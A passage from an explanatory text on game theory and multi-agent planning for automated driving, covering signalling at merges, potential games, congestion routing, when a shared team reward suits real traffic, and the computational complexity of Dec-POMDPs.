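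Once it does, she learns nothing from the signal, and her best reply is to open every time. The total falls to 1.00, the same as if the merging car had no indicator, so the signal's 0.30 benefit is lost. The merging car gets 3.00 instead of 2.30, while the lane car's loss doubles to 2.00. One selfish driver is enough to make the signal useless, even when the other has fully adopted the shared reward.

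In a larger model, one can check each agent's private information and ask whether an agent who knows one thing would want the others to believe another. Economists study this as "cheap talk", meaning signaling that doesn't itself reduce the sender's payoff. *Lecture 4* of Wolitzky's graduate course in game theory (2024) covers the main cases. If the sender wants the receiver to take the same action whatever the sender knows, as the merging car does, no equilibrium signal carries any information. The same is true, for practical purposes, in a zero-sum game. If sender and receiver have the same preferences, there is an equilibrium in which the sender reveals everything.

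Even then, there is always also a "babbling" equilibrium, in which the signal is meaningless and the receiver ignores it. In the merging example under the shared reward, one such equilibrium has the merging car always signal and the lane car always open. The total is then 1.00, and neither car can raise it alone. A shared reward removes the motive to mislead, but the agents still need a convention for what the signal means.

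As agents' interests move from identical to opposed, their signals tend to become vague before they become worthless. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyzes a sender who knows a number and wants a somewhat different action from the one the receiver would choose. It shows that in equilibrium the sender reveals only which of several intervals contains the number.

Suppose a driver merging from a ramp needs between 0 and 40 metres of extra gap, with every length equally likely. The lane driver wants to open exactly the gap he needs, but he wants 4 metres more for comfort. Each driver's loss is proportional to the square of the difference between the gap she opens and the gap that driver wants. He can't credibly report the exact length, because he would always add a few metres and she would learn to discount them. Wolitzky's equations for this case allow at most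 two messages, "less than 12 metres" and "more than 12 metres". She responds with 6 metres to the first and 26 to the second. A driver who needs exactly 12 metres wants 16, which is 10 metres from either response, so he is indifferent between the messages. Drivers who need less prefer the short gap, and drivers who need more prefer the long one.

If he wants only 2 metres more than he needs, three distinct messages can remain credible, with boundaries at about 5.3 and 18.7 metres, but none can if he wants 10 metres more. Sobel and Crawford show that the receiver's expected reward rises as the agents' preferences become more similar, if they use the most informative equilibrium available. So communication can still help when drivers in a traffic model have a modest conflict of interest, but a team planner that assumes exact and honest reports will overestimate what it can achieve.

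These results apply better to an indicator than to the car's own movement. Switching on an indicator involves almost no effort or risk. Nosing into the lane exposes the ramp driver to a crash, and a driver who can easily wait has less reason to accept that risk, so the movement can carry information that the indicator can't.

### One function for every driver's incentives

The deviation test examines one joint policy. A modeller might still hope to find some shared reward, not necessarily the sum, that gives every driver the right incentives under all joint policies. Such a function is called an exact potential. It is a function $\Phi$ of the joint policy for which

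$$\Phi(\pi_i',\pi_{-i}) - \Phi(\pi_i,\pi_{-i}) = J_i(\pi_i',\pi_{-i}) - J_i(\pi_i,\pi_{-i})$$

for every agent $i$, every pair of policies $\pi_i$ and $\pi_i'$, and every choice of policies $\pi_{-i}$ by the others. Whenever one agent alone changes policy, $\Phi$ changes by exactly that agent's own gain.

Equivalently, each agent's expected return splits into two parts, $J_i(\pi) = \Phi(\pi) + c_i(\pi_{-i})$, where $\Phi$ is the same for every agent and $c_i$ depends only on what the others do. Agent $i$ can't affect $c_i$, so it makes the same choices as it would if its reward were $\Phi$. A game with an exact potential therefore has the same deterministic Nash equilibria as the game in which every agent receives $\Phi$, a result that Liu, Kolmanovsky and colleagues (2022) use in *Potential Game-Based Decision-Making for Autonomous Driving*. In that sense, a modeller can replace a POSG that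 has an exact potential with a Dec-POMDP.

Monderer and Shapley, who developed the theory of these games in 1996, found a test that avoids the tedium of searching for $\Phi$ directly. The test takes any two agents, gives each of them two policies, and holds everyone else fixed. The two agents take turns switching policies until they return to where they started, which takes four steps, and the test adds up the gain of whichever agent moves at each step. If an exact potential exists, each gain is a change in $\Phi$, so the gains must cancel over the loop. Yildiz (2024), in *Potential Games*, states that a game has an exact potential if and only if the sum is zero for every such loop.

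One loop is therefore enough to rule out a potential. In the merging example, we can use the loop through the four joint policies in the table of separate rewards.

| Who changes policy | Change | What the other car does | Gain to the car that changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging car | From signalling only in need to always signalling | Opens if it reads a signal | +0.40 |
| Lane car | From opening on a signal to never opening | Always signals | +1.80 |
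| Merging car | From always signalling to signalling only in need | Never opens | 0 |
| Lane car | From never opening to opening on a signal | Signals only in need | −1.00 |

The gains add up to 1.20, so no single reward reproduces both cars' incentives. Rescaling the rewards doesn't change this. If we multiply the merging car's reward by a positive number $a$ and the lane car's by a positive number $b$, the sum becomes $0.40a + 0.80b$, which is never zero.

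One could settle for less and look for a shared reward that merely rises whenever a car's own reward rises, without matching the amount. For these four joint policies, such a function exists. But another loop among the 16 rules it out for the example as a whole. If the merging car always signals and the lane car opens on a signal, the lane car gains 1.60 by opening on silence instead, because it then opens only when it misreads. The merging car responds by never signalling and gains 2.40. The lane car gains 1.60 by switching back to opening on a signal, and the merging car gains 2.40 by going back to signalling all the time. They are now where they began, and the car that moved gained at every step. A shared reward would have to rise four times in a row and end up at its starting value. (The lane car could do even better by never opening, but a valid shared reward would have to get these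 moves right as well.)

### How close is close enough

For games that only nearly have a potential, Di, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *α-Potential Games for Decentralized Control of Connected and Automated Vehicles*, look for a function that matches every agent's gain to within an error $\alpha$. The joint policy that maximizes this function is then an $\epsilon$-Nash equilibrium with $\epsilon = \alpha$. This guarantee is useful when $\alpha$ is small compared with the rewards at stake, but in the merging example $\alpha$ is too large. The gains in the second loop add up to 8.00 over four steps, so any shared reward must misstate at least one of them by 2.00 or more, which exceeds the best total of 1.30.

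In *Game Projection and Robustness for Game-Theoretic Autonomous Driving*, Liu, Tseng and colleagues (2023) replace a game that has no potential with the closest game that has one, measured by the sum of squared differences. For the four joint policies in the table above, the closest potential spreads the discrepancy of 1.20 evenly, so the gains become 0.10, 1.50, −0.30 and −1.30. A planner that maximised the shared reward built from these gains would have the merging car always signal and the lane car never open a gap. The approximation captures the drivers' selfishness quite well, but a team that followed it would earn nothing.

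The same paper also derives a margin of error, which is how far the drivers' true costs can depart from the assumed ones before the computed equilibrium stops being an equilibrium. An automated car has to estimate what the people around it care about, so it needs some such margin even when the assumed game has an exact potential.

### Driving costs that pass the potential test

Many driving models pass. Liu, Kolmanovsky and colleagues prove that an exact potential exists when each car's cost has the form

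$$V_i = \alpha V_i^{\text{self}} + \beta \sum_{j\neq i} V_{ij}, \qquad V_{ij}=V_{ji}.$$

The term $V_i^{\text{self}}$ depends only on the car's own manoeuvre and covers factors such as comfort, fuel and keeping to a desired speed. The term $V_{ij}$ depends on the manoeuvres of cars $i$ and $j$, for example as a penalty for getting too close, and must be the same for both cars. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ balance the two kinds of cost, and this $\alpha$ is unrelated to the error above. *Real-Time Solution-Seeking for Game-Theoretic Autonomous Driving via Time-Distributed Iterations* (2026) relies on the same condition.

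Liu, Kolmanovsky and colleagues add that most cost functions in earlier work on automated cars have this form or need only slight changes to fit it. This is encouraging for controller designers, but it is weak evidence about human drivers because engineers chose those functions partly for convenience.

A potential can exist even when the drivers disagree about who goes first. Suppose both drivers start by going, then switch actions in turn. Under the background section's payoff table, the main-road driver gains 11 by yielding, the ramp driver loses 3 by yielding, the main-road driver gains 4 by going again, and the ramp driver loses 12 by going again. These changes sum to 0, so a potential exists. One such shared reward is 0 when both go, 12 when only the main-road driver goes, 11 when only the ramp driver goes, and 8 when both yield. Whenever one driver switches, this reward changes by the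 same amount as that driver's own payoff.

The merging example fails the potential test because the signal lets each car influence an event that the two cars value differently. Without the signal, only the lane car's choice would matter, so its own reward would serve as a potential. That potential is highest when the lane car never opens, but the best total without a signal is 1.00, from always opening. So a game can pass the potential test and still have a poor equilibrium.

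Rescaling drivers' rewards can remove some of the differences between them without changing any driver's choices, so the equilibria stay the same. For example, a cautious driver may mind the same close pass twice as much as a bold one. *Deep Fictitious Play-Based Potential Differential Games for Learning Human-Like Interaction* (2025) gives each driver a personal weight $w_i$ on a safety cost and shows that the game then has a weighted potential, which becomes exact once each driver's reward is rescaled. Di and colleagues obtain a similar result when the weight that vehicle $i$ puts on being near vehicle $j$ is the product of $i$'s sensitivity and $j$'s influence. If a car gives its closeness to a lorry a weight of 1 and the lorry gives it a weight of 0.4, multiplying the lorry's whole reward by 2.5 makes the two penalties equal.

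When an exact potential exists, the modeller still has to remember that it isn't the total. In the driving model above, the potential is

$$\Phi = \alpha\sum_i V_i^{\text{self}} + \beta\sum_{i<j} V_{ij},$$

which counts each pair's penalty once. The total cost counts it twice, because both cars suffer it. Suppose a car can slow down at a cost of 3 to itself, and this reduces the danger penalty for it and for the car next to it from 4 to 2 each. Slowing down lowers the total cost by 1, since the two cars together save 4. But it raises the potential by 1, because the potential includes only one saving of 2, and it raises the car's own cost by the same amount. The car won't slow down, and neither will a team that minimises the potential.

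### Common travel times and Pigou's two roads

The best-known traffic problem with an exact potential is the choice of route. In 1973 Robert Rosenthal introduced what are now called congestion games. Each driver picks a set of road segments, and the cost of a segment depends only on how many drivers use it. Rosenthal gave a potential for these games, as *On Characterizations of Potential and Ordinal Potential Games* (2024) recounts:

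$$\Phi = \sum_{r}\sum_{k=1}^{n_r} c_r(k),$$

where $n_r$ is the number of drivers on segment $r$ and $c_r(k)$ is the time it takes when $k$ drivers use it. It is as if the drivers joined each segment one after another and each paid the travel time at the moment of joining. If a driver moves from segment A to segment B, the sum loses its last term for A, which is the time he was spending, and gains a new last term for B, which is the time he will now spend. The potential therefore changes by exactly the change in his own travel time.

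The construction works because everyone who uses a segment experiences the same travel time. Drivers may also have private reasons to prefer a route. *Controlling Traffic without Tolls* (2025) shows that a potential still exists when each route carries an extra penalty that doesn't depend on traffic.

An example by the economist Arthur Pigou shows why commuters are not in effect a team. Two roads lead into a city. The wide road always takes an hour. The narrow road takes $x$ hours when a share $x$ of the drivers use it. A driver on the narrow road never needs more than an hour, so in equilibrium everyone takes it, and everyone needs an hour. If half of the drivers took the wide road instead, they would still need an hour, but the other half would need only 30 minutes, and the average would fall to 45 minutes.

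With very many drivers, the inner sum in Rosenthal's formula becomes an integral. *Controlling Traffic without Tolls* credits this version to Beckmann and colleagues in 1956. For Pigou's roads, the potential and the average travel time are

$$\Phi(x) = \int_0^x z\,dz + (1-x) = \tfrac{1}{2}x^2 + 1 - x, \qquad C(x) = x^2 + 1 - x.$$

| Share on the narrow road | Potential | Average travel time (hours) |
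|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.25 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| 0.50 | 0.63 | **0.75** |
| 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.81 |
| 1 | **0.50** | 1.00 |

The potential keeps falling until every driver is on the narrow road, while the average travel time is lowest at an even split. The two minima differ because a driver who joins the narrow road considers his own travel time but ignores the delay he causes to everyone already on it. At the even split, a driver on the wide road could save half an hour by switching, so the best joint policy fails the deviation test.

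*How Bad is Selfish Driving?* (Zanardi, Sessa and colleagues, 2022) measures such losses with the price of anarchy, the total cost of the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total cost. For Pigou's roads it is 1/0.75, or about 1.33. Selfish route choice doesn't always cause a loss. *Autonomous Vehicles Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Routing Decisions* (Psarou, Akman and colleagues, 2025) simulates a two-route network with 22 drivers, where one of two equilibria also minimises total travel time.

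A modeller could thus write two different Dec-POMDPs for the same commuters. The first uses the potential as its shared reward (with the sign reversed, since it is a cost), and its solution predicts where self-interested drivers will end up. The second uses total travel time, also with the sign reversed, and its solution gives the routes that a controller of every car should assign. A modeller who presents the second solution as a forecast will be too optimistic.

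### Who pays for delay and who controls the software

The tests so far need numbers for each driver's reward, and nobody has reliable ones for real motorists. It is often quicker to ask who bears the loss when a car is delayed and who can change the software that drives it. If the same party bears the loss and can change the software for every agent in the model, a shared reward is a reasonable assumption.

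A company that runs a fleet of robotaxis fits this description. It can delay one taxi by two minutes to save five minutes elsewhere, and it can install the policy that does so in every car. The passenger who loses two minutes can't override it. She may book with a competitor next time, so the company's reward ought to include a penalty for annoying her, but the company still has only one reward. Traffic lights that belong to one city also fit. A light has no journey to finish, and the same authority programs all of them. Motorists have their own interests, but in such a model they are part of the environment.

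A platoon of lorries driving close together passes the test if one haulier owns them all. If they belong to different hauliers, each owner would prefer to follow, because the lorries behind save more fuel in the slipstream than the one in front. Di and colleagues observe that most research on platooning and lane changes gives the vehicles a shared objective. Decentralised versions remove the central computer but still assume full cooperation, even though distributing the decisions doesn't align the owners' interests.

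Private drivers fail on both counts, since each bears their own delay and controls their own car. *Cooperative Autonomous Vehicles that Sympathize with Human Drivers* (Toghi, Valiente and colleagues, 2021) calls highway merging inherently competitive for this reason. It says a central controller could easily give all vehicles one joint reward, but this isn't feasible on real roads. *Nocturne* (Vinitsky, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2022), a driving simulator built on recorded traffic, also treats driving as mixed-motive. It rewards each car for reaching its own destination, so two cars conflict only where they need the same stretch of road at the same time.

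Drivers' mix of cooperation and competition can also change within seconds. *Learning to Simulate Self-Driven Particles System with Coordinated Policy Optimization* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2021) describes drivers as self-interested agents who cooperate at one moment and compete at the next. According to the paper, training simulated drivers on the sum of everyone's rewards produces cars that sacrifice themselves for the group, which is not how people drive. That behavior might be right for a fleet operator controlling the cars, but it is an error in a model meant to imitate human drivers.

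Privately owned automated cars are a harder case, because the two questions have different answers. One manufacturer may write the software for a million cars, while the delays fall on a million owners. Toghi and colleagues treat cooperation among automated cars as symmetric, since all of them run the same policy, and contrast it with courtesy toward human drivers, who may not return it. Because of this symmetry, the lane car in the merging example could expect a gap in return on another day. But buyers may favour a brand that gets its owners there first, which would give manufacturers a reason to put their own customers ahead of other traffic. The summed score in Teng and colleagues' ramp model covers every automated car and no human driver. It suits a single operator better than a motorway of privately owned automated cars.

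When two rival fleets merge, only cars from the same company share a reward, so the merge is a game between two teams. Each company can give its own cars local policies and trust them to follow those policies, but it has to predict what the other company's cars will do.

### The best case for a shared reward on the road

A regulator may have good reason for wanting to maximise the drivers' total reward, since every minute of delay and every injury counts for the public whoever suffers it. A Dec-POMDP with the summed reward measures how well traffic could do, which justifies using the sum to compare joint policies. But using the sum this way doesn't change what any driver gains by departing from a joint policy. If a regulator sent half of Pigou's drivers down the wide road, any one of them could still save half an hour by disobeying. The regulator's preference makes the reward shared in practice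 only if the regulator can also dictate the software or change the drivers' payoffs, for instance with a toll.

The stronger argument for a shared reward is that everybody loses from a crash. Zanardi and colleagues build this into their model, in which each driver puts avoiding a collision ahead of comfort and speed. When a collision is a second away and the only question is how to prevent it, a joint policy that prevents it passes the deviation test, because no driver gains by causing a crash. The same situation can also pass the potential test, which requires the crash penalty to be equal for both drivers, or to become equal after rescaling. A shared reward is therefore a sound model for emergency braking and evasive steering, even between strangers.

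It is much less reliable a few seconds earlier, when the drivers are still settling who will give way. In the background section's payoff table, a collision gives each driver −10, and because both want to avoid it, each has a reason to bluff. If the ramp driver convinces the main-road driver that he can't stop, she will yield, and he will get 3 instead of 2.

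## How to estimate the cost of an exact solution

If the drivers in a scene do share a reward, finding their best joint policy is a computational problem. In the merging example, we could list all 16 joint policies and pick the best. We can see how quickly this becomes infeasible by counting the joint policies in a larger scene, and use complexity theory to see how much a better algorithm could help.

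### One action for every history

A local policy has to name an action for every observation history the agent might have when it acts. At the first step there is only one history, the empty one. If the agent can receive $|\Omega|$ different observations per step, it may have any of $|\Omega|$ histories at the second step, $|\Omega|^2$ at the third, and so on. Over a horizon of $h$ steps, the number of histories adds up to

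$$m = 1 + |\Omega| + \dots + |\Omega|^{h-1} = \frac{|\Omega|^h - 1}{|\Omega| - 1}.$$

An agent that chooses among $|A|$ actions after each of $m$ histories has $|A|^m$ local policies, and $n$ such agents have $|A|^{nm}$ joint policies. In the merging example, each car has two actions and two situations that matter, so the two cars have $2^4 = 16$ joint policies.

The number of joint policies grows fastest with the horizon. A policy for $h+1$ steps consists of a first action and then, for each observation, a policy for the remaining $h$ steps. If $p_h$ is the number of local policies for $h$ steps, then $p_{h+1} = |A|\,p_h^{|\Omega|}$. With two observations, one more step squares the number of local policies and then multiplies it by the number of actions. Adding another agent only multiplies the number of joint policies by $p_h$.

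### Dec-Tiger

In 2003, Nair and colleagues published Dec-Tiger, a small test problem that researchers still use. Two agents stand in front of two doors. A tiger is behind one door and a treasure is behind the other, with both arrangements equally likely. At each step, each agent listens, opens the left door or opens the right door. If both listen, each independently hears the tiger on the correct side with probability 0.85. If either opens a door, the tiger and the treasure are placed at random again, and the agents learn nothing from what they hear at that step.

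Karabulut and Braun (2026), in *The Curious Case of Exploding DecPOMDPs*, list the shared rewards:

| | Agent 2 listens | Agent 2 opens the tiger's door | Agent 2 opens the treasure's door |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 listens** | −2 | −101 | 9 |
| **Agent 1 opens the tiger's door** | −101 | −50 | −100 |
| **Agent 1 opens the treasure's door** | 9 | −100 | 20 |

The agents can't tell each other what they heard. If both listened once and then opened the door that seemed safe, they would pick different doors 25.5% of the time, and their two-step total would average about −14.2. Listening at both steps is better, for a total of −4. With three steps, the best plan is for both to listen twice. An agent that has heard the tiger on the same side both times then opens the other door, and an agent with conflicting readings listens again. This plan's total averages about 5.19.

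Finding that plan by brute force already means comparing millions of joint policies, as the formula shows:

| Horizon | Histories per agent | Local policies per agent | Joint policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| 2 | 3 | 27 | 729 |
| 3 | 7 | 2,187 | 4,782,969 |
| 4 | 15 | 14,348,907 | 2.1 × 10¹⁴ |
| 5 | 31 | 6.2 × 10¹⁴ | 3.8 × 10²⁹ |

A computer that evaluated a billion joint policies per second would need about five milliseconds for horizon 3, two and a half days for horizon 4 and 12 trillion years for horizon 5. In practice it would take longer, because each evaluation has to cover every joint history, and the number of joint histories quadruples with each step. The number of joint policies also grows with the number of possible observations. If each agent could hear five sounds instead of two, there would be about 7 × 10¹⁴⁸ joint policies for horizon 4.

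### Twenty cars for eight seconds

We can take realistic problem sizes from Nocturne, a driving simulator by Vinitsky and colleagues. It controls up to 20 cars for 80 steps of a tenth of a second each. At each step, a car has six accelerations, 21 steering angles and five head positions to choose from, which makes 630 possible actions. With 20 cars, there are $630^{20}$, or about 10⁵⁶, joint actions at a single step.

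If the drivers observed nothing and each carried out a fixed list of 80 actions, there would be about 10⁴⁴⁷⁹ joint plans. If each driver instead receives one yes-or-no observation per step, such as whether the road ahead is clear, each has about 1.2 × 10²⁴ possible histories, and the number of joint policies has about 7 × 10²⁵ digits. The number for real drivers would be larger still, because they see far more than one bit in each tenth-of-a-second step.

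A modeller can shrink the problem by using a coarser description. Suppose two cars can each brake, hold their speed or accelerate, see only whether their own path is clear, and decide once every two seconds. Over eight seconds, this model has the same number of joint policies as four-step Dec-Tiger, 2.1 × 10¹⁴. If the cars decide once a second, the count rises to about 2 × 10²⁴³. A model small enough for brute force therefore leaves out most of the timing that a merge depends on.

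### Why a large count doesn't prove a problem hard

A driver with a full view also has $3^{50}$, or about 7 × 10²³, possible policies when there are ten states, three actions and five steps. But dynamic programming finds the best one with only 150 calculations, by comparing three actions in each of ten states at each of five steps. We can therefore use the number of policies to estimate the work of a brute-force search, but not to determine whether a similar shortcut exists for Dec-POMDPs.

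Bernstein and colleagues turned planning into a yes-or-no question by asking whether a given model has a joint policy with a value of at least a given number $K$. Finding the best joint policy is at least as hard as answering this question, because anyone who has the best policy can calculate its value and compare it with $K$.

Complexity theory classifies such questions by how the time or memory needed to answer them grows with the length of the problem's description. P contains the problems a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of that length. PSPACE contains those it can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. EXP contains those it can solve in exponential time, and NEXP contains those for which it can check a proposed solution in exponential time. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the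 class and every other problem in the class can be translated into it efficiently, which makes it as hard as any problem in the class.

In 1987, Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis showed that the question is P-complete for MDPs and PSPACE-complete for POMDPs. Bernstein and colleagues later proved that it is NEXP-complete for Dec-POMDPs, even with only two agents and a horizon smaller than the number of states. The same holds for Dec-MDPs, in which the agents' combined observations always reveal the state. Sensors that together revealed the full state would therefore not make the problem easy in general if each agent still had to act on only its own observations.

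The condition on the horizon keeps policies from becoming too long to write down. A horizon of a billion steps takes only ten digits to specify, but a policy for that many steps would need an astronomically long table. Dec-Tiger has two states, so it meets the condition only for a horizon of 1, but adding a few states that never occur fixes this without changing the problem. The hardness result holds without the condition, since allowing longer horizons can't make the general problem easier.

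The complexity rises from PSPACE to NEXP because the agents' choices constrain each other. For a single driver with a blocked view, a planner can work through the tree of histories one branch at a time, keep the value of each finished branch, and reuse the memory for the next. This can take exponential time, but it needs little memory, because the best action after one history doesn't depend on the action after another.

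With two drivers, the branches interact. In the merging example, the lane car can't tell whether the merging car needs a gap, so it has to respond to a signal the same way in both cases. When a planner chooses the lane car's response in one branch, it also fixes the response in the other, and it has to keep track of these commitments. A larger problem may have exponentially many of them.

### Guess a joint policy, then check it

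Bernstein and colleagues show that the problem belongs to NEXP by describing how the guessing machine would solve it. The machine guesses a complete joint policy and writes it down. This takes exponential time because the horizon is smaller than the number of states, which makes the number of histories at most exponential in the size of the description. The machine then follows every joint history under that policy, calculates the expected total reward, and answers yes if it is at least $K$.

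In the merging example, the answer is yes for $K = 1.2$, because the machine could guess one of the two joint policies worth 1.30, and no for $K = 1.4$, because no joint policy is worth that much. A real computer can't rely on lucky guesses, and if it tries every joint policy in turn, the time grows doubly exponentially, as the count for Dec-Tiger did.

### Two agents who have to agree on a floor plan

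Belonging to NEXP only limits how hard the problem can be. To show that it is as hard as any problem in the class, Bernstein and colleagues translated a known NEXP-complete puzzle into a Dec-MDP. The puzzle is to decide whether a set of tile types can cover a square board so that every pair of neighbours is compatible and the corner square has tile-0. The puzzle's description lists the tile types, the compatibility rules and the width of the board, but not the squares. A board 1,024 squares wide has more than a million squares, but 20 binary digits can identify each one.

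The Dec-MDP is like questioning two suspects in separate rooms who claim to know a valid tiling. For the board that is 1,024 tiles wide, the Dec-MDP has five phases and lasts 44 steps.

1. **Select (1 step).** For each agent, the process chooses at random one digit of the address that the agent is about to receive, and fixes its value. Each agent sees which digit of the other's address the process will check later, but not which of its own.
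2. **Generate (21 steps).** Each agent receives the address of a random square, digit by digit. The state keeps only the two digits chosen earlier. If it kept the full addresses, the Dec-MDP would need exponentially many states, and the translation would no longer be efficient.
3. **Query (1 step).** Each agent names a tile for its square, without knowing the other's square.
4. **Echo (20 steps).** Each agent repeats its address digit by digit. The process deducts a point if the checked digit is wrong, and works out whether the two squares are the same or adjacent.
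5. **Test (1 step).** If the squares are the same, the tiles have to match, and if they are neighbours, the tiles have to be compatible. If both agents received the corner square, both must have said tile-0. A violation costs a point.

The agents must choose their tiles before they repeat their addresses. Otherwise, the process would reveal whether their squares were neighbours, and they could use that to choose their tiles. An agent can't safely lie about its address, because the process might check any digit.

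If a valid tiling exists, the agents can agree on it beforehand, answer from it, repeat their addresses correctly and never lose a point. If none exists, any set of answers breaks a rule for some pair of addresses. Since no reward is positive, even a tiny chance of losing a point makes the expected total negative. A planner that could decide whether any joint policy reaches $K = 0$ could therefore decide whether a valid tiling exists.

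Each agent sees one digit of its partner's address, which is a possible loophole. If that digit differs from the same digit in the agent's own address, the agent knows that the squares are different. If the digits agree, the squares might be the same, so the agent has to give the answer its partner would give for that square. Bernstein and colleagues show that the answers given when the digits agree all come from one tiling, which obeys the rules.

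Writing a highway code is difficult for a similar reason. Each rule has to be based on what a driver can see, but it also has to fit what every other driver might do based on different information. Changing the rule for one situation can therefore force changes in many others.

### What is certain and what depends on EXP and NEXP

No polynomial-time algorithm exists for Dec-POMDPs. Such an algorithm would make it possible to solve every problem in NEXP in polynomial time, and mathematicians have proved that P and NEXP are different classes. The case against a fast method for POMDPs is weaker, because nobody has proved that P and PSPACE differ.

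Bernstein and colleagues' further claim, that the worst cases take more than exponential time, depends on EXP and NEXP being different. Most complexity theorists believe they are, but nobody has proved it. If the classes were equal, some exponential-time method would solve short-horizon Dec-POMDPs, which would still be slow but far faster than doubly exponential time. For a problem of size 10, $2^{10}$ is about a thousand, while $2^{2^{10}}$ has 309 digits.

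The proof that no polynomial-time algorithm exists doesn't rely on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long it takes to solve the logic problem 3-SAT.

These results describe how the difficulty of the worst cases grows with problem size. Small problems can still be solved, and planners have found exact solutions to five-step Dec-Tiger by evaluating far fewer than its 3.8 × 10²⁹ joint policies. Separate rewards can make planning harder. Goldsmith and Mundhenk's *Competition Adds Complexity* places contests between two teams in a class at least as hard as NEXP.

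### Settling for nearly the best

A modeller might accept a joint policy guaranteed to be within some margin $\epsilon$ of the best. The tiling proof doesn't rule this out. Two random squares on the 1,024-wide board are the same or adjacent only a few times in a million. Two agents who know nothing about the puzzle can therefore be almost optimal if they always say tile-0 and repeat their addresses correctly, because they lose at most a few millionths of a point on average.

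Rabinovich, Goldman and Rosenschein (2003), in *The Complexity of Multiagent Systems*, showed that approximation doesn't lower the worst-case complexity. They represented teams of agents as multi-prover interactive protocols, in which a verifier with limited time questions several provers who can't talk to one another. Complexity theorists had already found that such protocols can settle every problem in NEXP and reject false claims with high probability. If two agents act as the provers and receive a reward when the verifier accepts, their best expected reward is much higher for a true claim than for a false one. An algorithm that always came within a small margin of the best value could therefore tell true claims from false ones, so finding a near-optimal joint policy is also NEXP-complete.

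This rules out a fast method with a guarantee for every Dec-POMDP, but a modeller can still get a guarantee for a particular one. In the merging example, a planner that saw everything and controlled both cars would earn 1.50, and no joint policy can earn more. A joint policy worth 1.30 is therefore at most 0.20 short of the best, and the modeller can establish this without checking the other 15 joint policies.

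### Traffic that never stops

A merge lasts only seconds, but modelling a motorway that operates around the clock calls for an infinite horizon. Dibangoye, Buffet and Simonin note in *Structural Results for Cooperative Decentralized Control Models* that, with an infinite horizon, it is undecidable whether some joint policy reaches a given value. This means that no algorithm can answer the question correctly for every model, however much time it has. The same is true for a single agent with a blocked view, so the difficulty doesn't come from having several drivers.

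Discounting makes approximation possible again in principle. If all rewards lie between 0 and some maximum, rewards after step $h$ contribute at most a fraction $\gamma^h$ of the largest possible total, so a planner can cut the problem off once that fraction is small enough. With $\gamma = 0.99$, getting below 1% takes 459 steps, or about 46 seconds if each step lasts a tenth of a second. The resulting finite problem has a horizon almost six times as long as Nocturne's.

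### Easier problems, and whether cars fit them

Exact planning takes much less computation under some restrictions on how agents affect each other. The table compares the main restrictions with what happens when cars can block or hit each other. NP, which appears in the table, is a smaller class than NEXP because the machine has only polynomial time to guess and check, so the guess has to be short.

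| Restriction | Worst case | Does it allow for cars that block or hit each other? |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent's movements, observations and rewards are independent of the others' | P | No |
| In a Dec-MDP, movements and observations are independent, but the reward is joint | NP-complete | Only as a penalty, between cars that can't see each other |
| Agents interact through a small number of specified events | NP | Only if few encounters matter |
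| Agents interact only by changing which actions are available to others | NEXP-complete | It allows for blocking |
| Agents share all their observations at once and for free | P if the observations reveal the state, otherwise PSPACE | Yes |

If everything is independent, each agent has its own MDP, and a planner can solve these separately. This suits cars on different roads.

*Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* proves that the problem is NP-complete when the agents are linked only by a joint reward and their combined observations reveal the state. In this case, each agent knows exactly where it is, learns nothing about the others, and moves without being affected by them. Its current position makes its earlier observations irrelevant, so its policy needs only one action for each position and time step. With ten positions and eight steps, that policy has 80 entries, whereas one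 based on full histories would need more than 11 million. The paper left open whether anything similar holds when the combined observations don't reveal the state.

The paper's running example has two robots that try to meet on a grid without seeing each other. If there is a single meeting point and every move costs the same, each robot only has to take its own best route, and the problem is in P. Without independent movements and observations, the problem remains NEXP-complete even if the robots have a goal. Two taxis returning to the same depot on separate roads could fit the easy version. The paper notes that independence fails as soon as two robots can push the same obstacle, and it also fails for cars on a ramp because they can block each other.

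A modeller could try to restore independence by letting simulated cars pass through each other and subtracting a large penalty from the reward when they overlap. Collisions then affect the reward but not the cars' movements, which is acceptable if the best joint policy almost never causes one. This doesn't make observations independent, because a driver who brakes on seeing another car is using information that depends on that car. In the merging example, independent observations would mean that the lane car couldn't see the signal. The best value would drop from 1.30 to 1.00, and the exact solution would be to a less useful problem.

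Allen and Zilberstein's *Complexity of Decentralized Control* examines what happens if the agents are only slightly less independent. If the team reward is the sum of the agents' own scores, but the agents can still affect each other's movements and observations, the problem is again NEXP-complete. A reward that sums the cars' speeds therefore doesn't make planning easy when one car can slow another.

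Agents may also have separate tasks that affect each other only through certain events, such as one agent finishing a job that another needs done before it can continue. At the ramp, the lane car could open a gap, changing what happens when the other car tries to merge. In general, this case is also NEXP-complete, but it drops to NP if the number of dependencies grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of states. Doubling the number of states then allows only a fixed number of extra dependencies. One planned merge between two lorries might have few enough dependencies, but in dense traffic almost any car could get in another's way at almost any moment.

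Allen and Zilberstein's third case is the closest to cars that block each other. Two people go about their own business but share one rowboat for crossing a stream, so whoever takes it removes that option for the other. Agents who interact only in this way still face a NEXP-complete problem. A gap in traffic is much like the rowboat, since the car that fills it stops others from merging there. Allen and Zilberstein point out that the worst case needn't be typical, and that specialised methods have solved interesting examples of both the event-based and the rowboat kind. A modeller who relies on such a method has to test it on the scene in question, because the problem's complexity class doesn't guarantee that it will work there.

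### What a perfect radio would change

Sharing observations is the only restriction in the table that doesn't limit how cars physically affect each other. If every car instantly received everything the others observed, a planner could treat the team as a single agent controlling all the cars. The problem would be an MDP if the combined observations revealed the state, and a POMDP otherwise.

Even the MDP could be too large to solve in practice. The time to solve it is polynomial in the size of its full description, which lists the consequences of every joint action, and 20 cars with 630 actions each have about 10⁵⁶ joint actions. Sharing information removes the extra computation needed when cars act on separate histories, but the number of joint actions still grows with the number of cars.

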